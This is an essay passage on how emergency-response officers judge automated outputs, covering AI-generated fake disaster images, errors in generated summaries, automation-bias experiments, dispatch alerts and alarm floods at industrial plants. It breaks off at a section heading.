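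People's judgment, like an AI model's output, depends on the examples they have learned from. Someone who has watched a river for forty years may have seen only one or two extreme floods, and can be confidently wrong about the next. The officer should therefore ask for observations before opinions. "Is the water over the footpath?" is a better question than "Does it look bad?" because the answer depends less on what the caller is used to.

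If the answer contradicts the output, she should first check that both refer to the same place and time. If nobody picks up the phone, she has learned nothing about the river, and the flood may already have cut the line.

### What the output leaves out

A blank area on a map may mean that someone looked and found nothing, or that nobody looked. Drone teams usually fly where managers already expect damage, so their maps cover little else. In several instances in the forecasting projects Utkar describes, the areas with the weakest data were also the most vulnerable. Their risk scores were sometimes lower than conditions on the ground suggested, because reports of displaced people arrived late or not at all. Analysts learned to mark such areas for closer review instead of giving them lower priority.

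A ranking also doesn't show the choices its designers made, and different choices are why the two vulnerability rankings of Burkina Faso's communes conflict. In *Comparing hierarchical and inductive methods reveals fundamental differences in social vulnerability rankings*, Savelberg, Casali and colleagues found that three quarters of the 351 communes differed by more than 100 places between the two lists. Two random rankings would put only about half of the communes that far apart, so the disagreement is more than random error around a shared ranking.

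The lists differ because the methods emphasise different factors. In INFORM, the theory-based index, aid dependency, inequality and certain vulnerable groups raised communes' vulnerability rankings most. The most vulnerable communes under SoVI, the statistical method, had many displaced people and often a history of conflict, climate hazards and malnutrition. Both methods allow strengths to offset weaknesses. Savelberg and colleagues doubt that this always makes sense, and question whether access to television helps a commune cope with an influx of displaced people.

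An official with both lists could start with communes near the top of both. Where the lists disagree, she should look at the components that matter for the decision. If she is distributing tents to displaced families, their number in each commune is a better guide than either rank.

The comparison cannot show which list is closer to the truth, because it did not test the lists against later harm. *Ranking the wrong places* (2026) tests an Italian vulnerability index against flood losses. Among provinces struck by the same event, the correlation between the index and the losses was −0.013, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Nineteen of the index's 49 components were national figures repeated for every province, so they could not distinguish one province from another. An official could spot this by reading down the columns. A different way of combining the data reached about two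 thirds of the highest correlation that the noisy loss records allowed, while the published index reached a tenth.

### What a half-accurate damage map can support

Data-Smart City Solutions' *How AI Helps Cities Manage Disaster Response Data* reports that emergency managers in Florida were open to working with 50 per cent accuracy if the results came within a day. They were taking part in tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imaginary disaster, and errors are easier to accept there than in a real hurricane. The account comes from Thomas Manzini, one of CLARKE's developers.

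An accuracy of 50 per cent is much better than chance on a map with five damage classes, where random labels would be right 20 per cent of the time, but it may be no better than chance on a map that only separates damaged from undamaged houses. Suppose a hurricane has destroyed 50 of a town's 1,000 houses, and a five-class model labels half the houses in each class correctly and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other four classes. It would label 25 of the destroyed houses as destroyed, along with about 119 others, so a "destroyed" label would be right about one time in six. Whole streets are easier to tell apart, because the model would label about 20 houses as destroyed on a street of 40 destroyed houses and about five on a street of 40 intact ones.

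Such a map can support decisions about areas, as long as someone will soon correct any mistakes in them. Managers can use it to choose which streets the survey teams visit first, where to fly the next drone and how much outside help to request. It does not justify skipping a house in the search for survivors, condemning it or rejecting its owner's claim for aid. It is also a poor guide to routes, because a single blocked stretch that it misses will stop an ambulance, even if the rest of the map is accurate.

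In CLARKE's tests, the best model that Manzini, Perali and Murphy tried had a macro F1 score of 0.554 on disasters absent from its training data, and random labels scored 0.175. Macro F1 combines how many houses of each class the model found with how many of its labels were right, then averages over the five classes, so it does not translate directly into a share of houses. During Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024, mismatches between the outlines and the photographs cut performance by at least 39.1 per cent. Staff had to move outlines by hand, and they inspected every result before passing it on. The finding that practitioners accept errors is harder to interpret because the 91 practitioners the team trained asked only one question about how well the model performed.

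### Fabricated pictures

A magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire, in north-west England, on the night of 3 December 2025. A picture then appeared on social media that seemed to show severe damage to Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs Britain's rail infrastructure, learned of the picture at 00:30 GMT, according to Misbar's *UK rail disruptions after AI-generated image bridge collapse circulates* (2025). The company immediately stopped trains over the bridge and sent engineers. 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025) reports that the stoppage lasted about an hour and a half and delayed 32 passenger and freight services. The bridge was intact. The picture was probably AI-generated, though the law firm CMS noted two weeks later, in *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), that its precise origin was still unverified.

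Network Rail's staff could check the bridge itself, so they didn't need to settle that question. Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025) reproduces an answer by the rail minister, Lord Hendy, who said that the company treated the picture like an unconfirmed call from a member of the public. It responds to such calls by restricting or stopping trains and sending staff to inspect, while also gathering information from drivers, cameras and structural sensors. This was sensible by the cost-loss rule, since a night-time delay does little harm compared with a train crossing a broken bridge. Nightly hoaxes would make the delays add up, though a camera on the bridge would reduce them.

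Some of the fake wildfire pictures that circulated in British Columbia in the summer of 2025 exaggerated the fires and others played them down, according to PetaPixel's *Wildfire Service Condems AI Images Spreading on Social Media* (2025). The province's wildfire service published two examples, which showed dramatic scenes of aircraft fighting fires. Global News' *BC Wildfire Service warns of sharing AI-generated images of fires* (2025) reports that they misrepresented the terrain and the size and behaviour of the fires. A self-described "digital creator" had posted one of them on 31 July with a caption about a fire near Peachland, according to CKPG Today's *BC Wildfire Service warns AI photos spread misinformation and uncertainty* (2025). The service warned that such pictures could affect evacuation decisions, but these articles identify no decision that the pictures changed.

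For a dispatcher, pictures that understate a fire may be more dangerous than pictures that exaggerate it. A false picture of flames prompts her to check, but if she sees a false picture of a quiet hillside, she may decide she doesn't need to. An unverified picture can therefore be a good reason to start checking, but it isn't a good reason to stop.

Software meant to detect fakes is little help here. In *AI Detection Was Built for Faces. Climate Deception Targets Environments*, anlen and Wojciak (2026) explain that developers built most detectors to find manipulated faces, and that the tools are often unreliable when a scene contains no people. Investigators had this problem with a video of the June 2025 bombing of Tehran's Evin prison. Forgers can also add artificial smoke or explosions to real footage. A picture of a burning hillside may be false even if a detector flags nothing.

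Genuine footage can also mislead. Digital Trends' *AI's latest problem is deepfake disaster content for farming engagement* reports that after earthquakes in Venezuela, people posted real videos of other disasters relabeled with new locations. It advises treating disaster footage as unverified until someone has confirmed its location, date and original uploader.

False inputs can also come from official channels. Grist's *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* describes a county emergency manager in Alabama who asked a chatbot for a graphic of where Hurricane Isaias might bring high winds and published the result, which was not meteorologically accurate. An inaccurate map posted online during a 2017 flood in California caused an unnecessary mass evacuation, according to a federal study cited in Grist's *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation*.

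### Generated summaries

A generated summary can be wrong even when the model has invented nothing. *Beyond the algorithm*, by Mahanta and Johnson, describes several such errors in GANNET SituationHub, which collects documents about a crisis and uses a language model to combine them into an overview. After the March 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, the system took in government propaganda as crisis news. A local information unit noticed it during a manual review, and staff removed it. In another case the text cited a UNICEF document, but the information came from a similar document about Cameroon. The system also merged Gaza and the West Bank into one account, which obscured how severe conditions in Gaza were, until staff reconfigured it to treat each governorate separately.

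Each of these errors came from a real document, so a reader who only confirmed that the sources existed would have missed them all. She has to open the document, find the sentence and check that it is about the right place and date. She will also catch invented facts this way, because she won't find a sentence that states them.

A summary can also drop qualifications. Suppose a field report reads "One resident says the north bridge is cracked; no crew has reached it", and the summary reads "The north bridge is cracked". The reader should check whether phrases in the source such as "up to", "as of" or "not confirmed" survived in the summary. If three agencies then copy the resident's claim into their own reports, the next summary may read "Several agencies report a cracked bridge". Tracing those reports to their origin would show that they all repeat one resident's claim and count as one piece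 of evidence.

In an account from Data Friendly Space, the organisation that runs the system, Mahanta and Johnson describe errors that its staff caught but give no error rate. Even a good rate from elsewhere might not apply to another office's documents, but an office can estimate its own, for example by picking 60 statements at random from past summaries and tracing each one to its source. If it finds no errors, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 5 per cent (a rule of thumb is to divide 3 by the number of statements checked). At that rate, a summary with 20 statements would contain one error on average.

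### Which checks to make when minutes count

People may sometimes drown while an officer checks photographs, but the checks are often not the main cause of delay. In the drone exercise, the upload took about an hour, and looking at a photograph would have added a minute. Many checks can also run alongside the response, as in Lancaster, where trains stood still while staff checked whether the bridge was damaged.

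A check that has to come before the action is worth its delay if it prevents more harm than it causes. Let p be the probability that the output is right, C the harm of acting on a wrong one, d the share of wrong outputs that the check would expose, and D the extra harm from the delay if the output is right. The officer should check first when:

(1 − p) × d × C > p × D

The hilltop camera's alerts are true 32 per cent of the time. A ten-minute phone call would expose 80 per cent of the false ones, but would let a real fire do another $20,000 of damage. Sending a crew costs $2,000. Calling first would therefore save an average of $1,088 in needless trips but add an average of $6,400 in fire damage, so the crew should leave at once and turn back if the call reveals a false alarm. At the hospital, a needless evacuation does $2 million of harm. If the alarm is 90 per cent likely to be true and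 a ten-minute delay in a real emergency would do $100,000 of harm, calling first would prevent an average of $160,000 of harm and cause an average of $90,000, so staff should call first. If the delay would do more than about $178,000 of harm, they should start evacuating immediately.

These figures are invented, and the formula assumes that the check never leads anyone to reject a true alarm. If it sometimes does, the case for waiting is weaker. The formula also does not justify skipping checks before an attack, for the same reasons that the cost-loss rule does not apply there.

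An office can agree on the order in advance. The times below are rough and will differ from place to place.

| Check | Time | Finish it before |
|---|---|---|
| Read the time and place of the observation | Seconds | Almost any action |
| Open the reading, photograph or report behind the output | Up to a minute | Diverting crews from other work |
| Compare it with a source that does not share its errors | A few minutes | Closing a main road for long |
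| Question someone on the spot | About ten minutes | Evacuating a hospital, unless the danger is immediate |
| Send someone to inspect | Half an hour or more | Condemning a house, reopening a bridge or sending people home |

An all-clear needs one of the slower checks, because people who receive it stop protecting themselves. Network Rail stopped trains because of a picture, but it sent engineers to the bridge before it let trains run again.

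## Deciding when there are only seconds or minutes

Some decisions must be made before even the quick checks are finished. The duty officer then has to act on what she can take in at a glance, and the automated output is usually the easiest part to take in. Experiments only partly support the common fear that staff in this position will do whatever the software recommends. People have also done great harm by acting against correct data.

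### Recognising a pattern and testing a plan

Kern, Hüttenbrenner and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Making in Emergency Response Organisations*, argue that commanders at a fire or an industrial accident rarely have time to follow the sequence that command manuals often describe: collect information, analyse it, list several options, compare them and choose the best. They draw on the psychologist Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision model, which describes what experienced responders do instead. A responder recognises the situation as one of a familiar kind, and this brings a plausible action to mind. She imagines carrying it out and goes ahead if it works. Otherwise she alters it or thinks of another.

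An officer who has handled floods before might think at once of sending a fire engine to the campsite. She pictures it on the access road, remembers that this road floods first, and changes the plan so that the engine stops on high ground and the campers walk up to it. Considering this one plan and adjusting it once may take her ten seconds.

The method depends on recognising the right pattern. In 2013 firefighters in West, Texas, began a conventional attack on a fire at a fertiliser depot. Ammonium nitrate stored there detonated and killed several of them. Kern and colleagues give conflicting accounts of what the crews knew. In one, they had heard about large quantities of the chemical but did not expect the fire to turn into an explosion so quickly. In the other, information about its presence and quantity was not readily available. Either way, the crews saw what looked like a building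 fire, and their routine for building fires favoured going in. Testing the plan mentally would not have saved them, because someone who imagines fighting a building fire does not imagine a detonation.

Software could help most in such a case by supplying the one fact that doesn't fit the familiar pattern, such as a line on the dispatch screen about what the building contains. Kern and colleagues warn that systems that present a lot of raw data without helping responders interpret the situation can add to their mental load.

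Advice may also come too late to matter. *Aided Decision Processes in Dynamic Events* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants made a series of linked decisions while watching the output of a decision-support system. Most made up their minds at the first stage, so later advice had to change their minds. The weight they gave the system depended on how accurate they thought it was, and they were not always right about that. They also typically took longer to decide when they used it. An office that buys such a system to save time should therefore measure how long its staff take to decide with and without it.

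### Looking less when time is short

People in a hurry examine less of the evidence, and their own judgement gets worse. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) cites research in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. They were correct about 60 per cent of the time when they saw the faces for a fifth of a second, and nearly 90 per cent when they had two seconds or more.

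An aid can shorten the search further. Hua and colleagues describe a medical search task in which people who had an aid searched less of the image when time was short. Researchers can measure how much people look at before deciding by hiding the image and having them uncover parts of it with the mouse, as Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) did with X-rays in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*.

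Looking less and relying more is not always a mistake. What matters is who is more likely to be right when the person and the aid disagree. For a yes-or-no question, let h be the share of cases that the person judges correctly on her own, and a the share that the aid gets right. If their errors are independent, which they would not be if both misread the same blurred photograph:

probability that the aid is right when they disagree = a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

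Suppose the aid is right 70 per cent of the time. An unhurried officer who is right 80 per cent of the time should usually trust herself when they disagree, because the aid is right in only 37 per cent of those cases. If hurry cuts her accuracy to 60 per cent and the aid's stays the same, the aid is right in 61 per cent of their disagreements, and she should usually follow it. Greater reliance on the aid under time pressure is therefore not enough to show automation bias, since it can be reasonable.

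### What happens when the advice is wrong

Hua and colleagues tested how 129 American adults relied on a simulated facial recognition system when hurried. The participants compared 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. They gave an answer, saw the system's answer, and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time. Seeing its answers raised their accuracy from about 63 to 78 per cent when they had two seconds, and from about 68 to 80 per cent when they had ten.

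The participants changed their answer on 17.7 per cent of trials when given two seconds and 14.8 per cent when given ten. Part of the difference arose because hurried first answers contained more mistakes for a good system to correct. When the system was wrong, its answer lowered accuracy at every time limit, but not significantly more at two seconds. The system made only two errors at each time limit, so this is weak evidence that hurry makes no difference.

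Participants' confidence predicted whether they would switch better than the system's correctness did. Those who had guessed changed their answer to match the system on 30 per cent of the trials where it was right and 33 per cent of those where it was wrong. Among those who had felt sure, the share was 6.7 per cent in both cases. These shares include trials on which the person and the system already agreed. Participants would have scored 92.3 per cent if they had copied the system every time. Most of the mistakes in their final answers came on trials where the system had been right.

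Experts in their own field made a similar error about as often with a deadline as without one. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology staff, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later the staff repeated the task with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round they judged half the images under a ten-second countdown. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, the level a common genetic test requires.

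Participants abandoned a correct estimate after wrong advice in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, about 7 per cent each. With counts this small, the true difference could be as large as about four percentage points in either direction. No group repeated the task without AI, so some of the reversals may also have been ordinary variation.

The deadline did change how far people moved towards the advice. Rosbach and colleagues measured this on a scale from 0 to 1:

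reliance = |final − first estimate| / (|final − advice| + |final − first estimate|)

A pathologist who first estimates 20 per cent, sees an AI estimate of 60 and settles on 40 has a reliance score of 0.5, because she moved halfway to the AI's estimate. Her estimate also crossed the 25 per cent line. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. In the cases where wrong advice overturned a correct estimate, the final answers were off by an average of 19 percentage points without the countdown and 28 with it. Staff with more experience relied on the advice less.

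AI advice still cut the average error under the countdown from 15.3 to 12.2 percentage points. But it changed 38 calls about the 25 per cent line from right to wrong, and only 29 from wrong to right. Advice can improve the average estimate while making a particular yes-or-no decision worse, so an office should measure how advice affects the decision it has to make.

### Soldiers and simulated attacks

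*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on decisions about force, in which 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels played drone pilots. In each scenario they had 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without an AI recommendation. They attacked in 96 per cent of scenarios where an attack was clearly justified and in 2 per cent where it clearly was not. In the morally difficult ones, where an attack might harm civilians and holding back might harm allied troops, they attacked 60 per cent of the time.

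Salatino and colleagues report only one factor that changed the attack rate, the kind of scenario, though participants felt somewhat less responsible when they had AI advice or little time. An attack rate can miss automation bias because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If wrong advice to attack produces ten extra attacks and wrong advice to hold fire prevents ten others, the rate stays the same despite twenty errors.

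*Split-Second Decisions* describes an experiment that avoids this problem. Cadets and officers again played drone operators, and the AI recommendations were sometimes obviously wrong. Participants were more likely to make the wrong choice when the AI recommended it, but time pressure did not increase this effect. The set-up is so similar to that of the Brussels experiment that the two may share participants, and they should not count as independent findings.

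Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Military Academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age from nine countries. Participants had ten or seven seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The main comparison uses only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the right answer for themselves.

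The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of all these trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age, knowledge of AI and accuracy in practice rounds. The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested an adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when they read that it had been tested extensively, and in 4.6 per cent when they read that testing was still under way. Members of the public hardly distinguished between the two.

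Kahn and colleagues suggest that training may explain the difference, but concede that they cannot prove it. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had made AI errors familiar to many people. Every trial had a time limit, so the results don't show the effect of time pressure.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. The 45 per cent figure probably overstates the problem. For the public, it is based on 1,592 trials, roughly the number of all the easier rounds in which they received AI advice, so it seems to include trials in which people already had the right answer and had no reason to change it.

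### Why the results conflict

Results from older experiments also conflict. In Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, people used an automated aid to assign uncrewed vehicles to missions. According to Salatino and colleagues' summary, people caught fewer of the aid's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25.

Rieger and Manzey's luggage-screening experiments gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray. Rosbach and colleagues cite the experiments as a case in which people relied less on an aid under time pressure, while Salatino and colleagues stress that participants accepted many wrong recommendations. These descriptions can both be true, since people may accept a lot of bad advice under either time limit but less under the shorter one, perhaps because weighing the advice takes time they would rather spend on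 the X-ray.

Some of the conflict arises because reliance can be measured in different ways. Under the countdown, the pathologists moved further towards the AI's advice, but wrong advice did not overturn correct answers more often. Time pressure would therefore appear to increase reliance if a study measured only the size of the shift, but not if it counted only reversals.

The effect of hurry also depends on when people see the advice and how reliable the aid is. In one of the luggage experiments, people saw the advice before they inspected the bag, and hurry made them less accurate with or without the aid. In the other, they inspected the bag first, and hurry made only those without the aid less accurate. In older simulations of drone operators, people in a hurry depended on the aid more, which improved results when it was reliable and worsened them when it wasn't.

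It is also unclear whether experts are less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) covers 37 studies of people using AI to analyse data or make decisions. Even among studies of systems that all suggested one answer for the user to accept or reject, some found automation bias in experts and others did not. Ziadeh and Knoche write that overloaded users may follow the AI to avoid the effort of the task or stop using it because it complicates the task, and that nobody yet understands which they will do. They also criticise the research for testing too few of the systems' intended users and for using tasks with too little context.

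None of these experiments put people in a real emergency. A countdown on a screen puts less pressure on people than a ringing telephone and a rising river, and Rosbach and colleagues note that pressure in a hospital usually comes from the number of cases. The results still give the duty officer reason to expect that wrong advice will sometimes lead her to abandon a correct judgement, even when she has time. They do not show that a short deadline always makes this more likely.

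### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

The opposite error, under-reliance, appeared in a trial on real emergency calls. When someone's heart stops, the dispatcher has to recognise it from what the caller says, send help and talk the caller through chest compressions. From September 2018 to December 2019, emergency services in Copenhagen used a model that processed the call audio and estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports what happened when an alert appeared on the dispatcher's screen for a random half of the calls the model flagged.

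The model was better at finding arrests than the dispatchers. Across the 169,049 calls it processed, it detected 85.0 per cent of them and the dispatchers 77.5 per cent. But showing the alerts made little difference. Among the 654 confirmed arrests in the trial, dispatchers recognised 93.1 per cent with the alert on their screen and 90.5 per cent without it, a difference that chance could explain. They took about 1.7 minutes in both groups. (Both rates are higher than 77.5 per cent because the trial included only arrests that the model had flagged, which may also have been easier for people to recognise.)

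The trial could not rule out a useful benefit. Its planners chose a sample large enough to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers who already recognise 90.5 per cent of arrests cannot improve by that much. The results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7.

In 22 calls, however, the dispatcher did not recognise the arrest even though a correct alert was on the screen. The dispatchers had some reason to doubt the alerts, since only 17.8 per cent were true, compared with 55.8 per cent of their own suspicions. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the tool gave no explanation for its alerts, so a dispatcher could not tell whether it had reacted to something she had missed. But by the cost-loss rule, even an alert that is probably false can justify acting, because a patient in cardiac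 arrest may die within minutes.

Later work has not settled whether such alerts help dispatchers. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a review from November 2025, reports that dispatchers still miss up to a quarter of cardiac arrests during the first call. It cites a retrospective analysis of 108,607 Copenhagen calls as evidence that machine learning has clear potential. Such an analysis can show that a model recognises arrests, but not that a dispatcher will act on the alert. The review also credits a group of technologies with better survival, including phone apps, drones that carry defibrillators and AI-assisted dispatch, but it does not separate out the effect of the dispatch alerts.

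### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues, who mention the case briefly, write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

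The US Navy's inquiry found that the data on the ship's displays were correct and that members of the crew misreported them. They called out that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, when the recorded data showed it climbing. If the inquiry was right, the captain acted on a spoken report that contradicted the correct output, rather than overruling that output himself.

Recognition-based decisions are open to this kind of failure because people who have taken an aircraft for an attacker may read later information as further signs of an attack. In principle, the remedy here would have been simple. Two altitude readings taken a few seconds apart show whether an aircraft is climbing, and a second person can read them from the display without hearing the first person's interpretation.

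Stanislav Petrov was right to distrust his screen in 1983, but the crew of the Vincennes would have done better to reread theirs. A rule that people should overrule software whenever they disagree with it would have helped Petrov but not the Vincennes crew. The duty officer can't protect herself from error by ignoring her banner, because her own understanding of the river may be wrong.

### Four ways to act before being sure

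One option for an officer who cannot finish her checks in time is to take a reversible step first. Suppose the access road to a campsite will flood in 60 minutes. A crew needs 20 minutes to drive there and 38 to move everyone out, so it has to leave within two minutes. The officer can send the crew now and use the 20-minute drive to ring the campsite and check the gauge before deciding whether to evacuate. If the alarm proves false, the crew can turn back without waking the campers.

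This works because the crew can easily turn back, and any evacuation would require the journey anyway. The case is weaker if the county has only one crew. Somebody also has to set a time for deciding whether to turn back, or the crew may arrive and start waking people simply because it is there.

A second option is to gain time without sending anyone. The officer should ask what sets her deadline, because a flashing banner can make the situation seem more urgent than it is. If the campers could walk to high ground in ten minutes without a crew, she has most of an hour. A warden watching the water can give her more time by reporting when it reaches the footpath. But waiting makes sense only if she expects to learn something before the deadline that could change her mind. In a cardiac arrest, there is hardly any time to gain.

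She can also follow a rule that her office agreed beforehand, when people could compare the two kinds of error calmly, with records in front of them. Blomberg and colleagues give the figures for such a rule in Copenhagen. If dispatchers had treated every alert as a cardiac arrest, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances, an increase of 2.7 per cent. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest recognised. Managers can debate whether that is worthwhile, but a dispatcher can't do so in the middle of a call. In the trial, dispatchers had instructions for what to do if they heeded an alert, but each still had to decide whether to heed it.

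Rules may not fit situations that the people who wrote them did not foresee. The firefighters in West, Texas, were following an established routine when they attacked the fire. A good rule should therefore list the conditions under which it no longer applies, such as explosives in the building or a gauge that has stopped sending readings. But the requirement for positive identification before attacking people should hold however little time there is.

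Finally, the officer can form her own view before she looks at the advice. If the two disagree, she knows that either she or the system has missed something. The luggage experiments give this approach some support, because hurrying did not measurably harm the performance of people who inspected the bag before they saw the aid's answer. The protection is incomplete, though, since participants in the face-matching experiment also answered first, and wrong advice still changed many of their correct answers.

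Committing early may also make her slower to accept good advice, especially if she decided at first glance. She can reduce that risk by noting both her judgment and how sure she is of it, and by deferring to the aid more readily when she was guessing and it has a good record. She can't form a judgment before seeing the banner, because she wouldn't have been thinking about the campsite without it. But before she opens the forecast behind the banner, she can look at the last few gauge readings and judge whether the river is rising.

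## Handling more alerts than people can examine

The duty officer can form her own view of one banner by reading the gauge first, but she has no time to do that for each banner when a storm brings them for forty places, even if all the floods are still hours away. This overload needs different remedies from a short deadline. A second dispatcher can't give a patient in cardiac arrest more minutes, and extending a deadline by an hour helps little if alerts keep arriving faster than the staff can clear them.

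### How overload appears in the logs

Suppose a regional control centre receives 240 alerts an hour and has three people to review them. Each reviewer gets 80 an hour, which leaves 45 seconds per alert. If examining an alert properly takes two minutes, the three can examine only 90 an hour. They can either hurry or take the full two minutes and let 150 alerts an hour pile up. If they take the full two minutes, 300 alerts will be waiting after two hours, and an alert that then joins the end of the queue will wait three hours and twenty minutes.

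A log that records when each alert arrived, when someone opened it and when they decided can show whether reviewers are letting the queue grow or hurrying. If the queue is growing, the oldest unopened alert gets older as the shift goes on. If reviewers are hurrying, review times fall whenever arrivals rise. When alerts are overwhelming reviewers, the log may also contain batch approvals, such as twenty decisions by one person in the same second, and alerts that someone silenced without opening. When a single alert has a short deadline, someone opens it at once and decides quickly, but the alerts around it get their usual time.

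These signs don't prove that reviewers are making mistakes. Twenty alerts may share a cause that the reviewer has already checked, and practice makes people faster. The office can find out by comparing reviewers' error rates in busy and quiet hours. A record of completed steps is less informative. Hou and colleagues cite a simulated cardiac emergency in which paramedics under high stress still carried out well-rehearsed checklist actions but communicated worse and remembered less of the case.

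### Three Mile Island

Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps supplying water to the steam generators of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, stopped working. Pressure rose in the cooling system. A relief valve opened to release it but then failed to close, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that over 100 alarms went off early in the accident and that the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that listed the alarms ran more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed, losing information. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the indicator light for the valve showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close it.

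At 4.11 a.m. an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the reactor building, a clear sign of a leak, but the operators did not realise what it meant. One of them, Craig Faust, later told the commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." The crew had already cut the emergency cooling flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100 because they believed the system held too much water. The falling water level exposed much of the reactor core, which was severely damaged. The commission concluded that the full flow would have prevented this even with the valve stuck open.

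The crew made that cut within minutes, but they had more than two hours to find the open valve, so a short deadline doesn't explain why they missed it for so long. Fewer alarms might not have been enough either. Their training had taught them to avoid overfilling the system. The instruments showed the pressure and temperature of the cooling water, but neither they nor any of the more than 100 alarms directly indicated that this combination meant the water was turning to steam.

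The President's Commission agreed that the operators' actions had turned an incident into a serious accident, but did not accept "operator error" as the fundamental cause. Burns and Roe, the firm that designed the plant, had recognised the danger of too many alarms while designing it but never resolved the problem. After an incident in April 1978, an operator complained to his superiors about the control room, but the utility took no corrective action. A shift supervisor testified that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit.

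### Milford Haven

Staff at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before an explosion on 24 July 1994, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a guidance page from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, so liquid kept entering part of the plant but could not leave by its normal route. About 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons eventually escaped and exploded. In the last eleven minutes the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to read them, let alone act on them.

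HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the excessive number of alarms as one of several failures. The control panel graphics gave no proper overview of the process, and the company had modified the plant without assessing the possible consequences. An overview comparing the liquid entering with the liquid leaving might have revealed the shut valve hours earlier, without any alarm. The summary also criticises attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. A shutdown would have spared the operators from diagnosing a fault while new alarms kept arriving. A duty officer dealing with a flood has no equivalent way to stop the river.

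### The alarm rates that industry now aims for

Five years after Milford Haven, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association published EEMUA 191, which became the leading guide to alarm systems in the process industries. A fourth edition came out in late 2024, according to PWE's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024). *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre, combines figures from the third edition with figures from American and international standards.

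| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator console in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Alarms that stay lit for a long time, such as 24 hours | Fewer than 5 or 10, depending on the source | More than 20 |

The guidance defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes, ending when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. If the two operators at Milford Haven shared the final alarms equally, each received about 125 in ten minutes. The target average of one alarm every ten minutes is based on the assumption that an operator needs about that long to assess a problem, act, and see the plant respond before dealing with the next one. The guidance also recommends giving about 80 per cent of alarms low priority, 15 per cent medium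 and 5 per cent high.

These figures are for large process plants with central control rooms, and the IChemE Safety Centre tells other industries to adjust them. HSE's principles apply more widely: every alarm should be useful, have a defined response, and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. If each flood banner takes twelve minutes of checking and telephoning, one officer can handle five an hour. Ten an hour would be too many, though that rate would not count as an alarm flood at a chemical plant.

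A target for the share of time spent in an alarm flood can also hide the hours that matter most. The barrage at Milford Haven lasted five hours, which is about 0.06 per cent of a year or 0.7 per cent of a thirty-day month, so a plant could have one as long and still meet the 1 per cent target. The IChemE Safety Centre says that a good alarm system is most useful when a plant is in trouble, which is when most alarm systems fail. An office should therefore look at its worst hour as well as its average.

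Alarms multiplied partly because they became easier to add. *Alarm Management* (2021), a presentation by ABB, an engineering company that sells alarm-management services, explains that each alarm on older panels took space and engineering effort, so engineers had to justify it. Modern software lets them add one with a click. At a gas-processing plant in Egypt, ABB reports, the number of alarms in a ten-minute period fell from 400 to 8 after a redesign, and shutdowns fell from 25 to 6 a year. The reduction in alarms is impressive, but a seller's success story without a comparison plant is weak evidence that it caused the fall in shutdowns.

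### What a filter gains and loses

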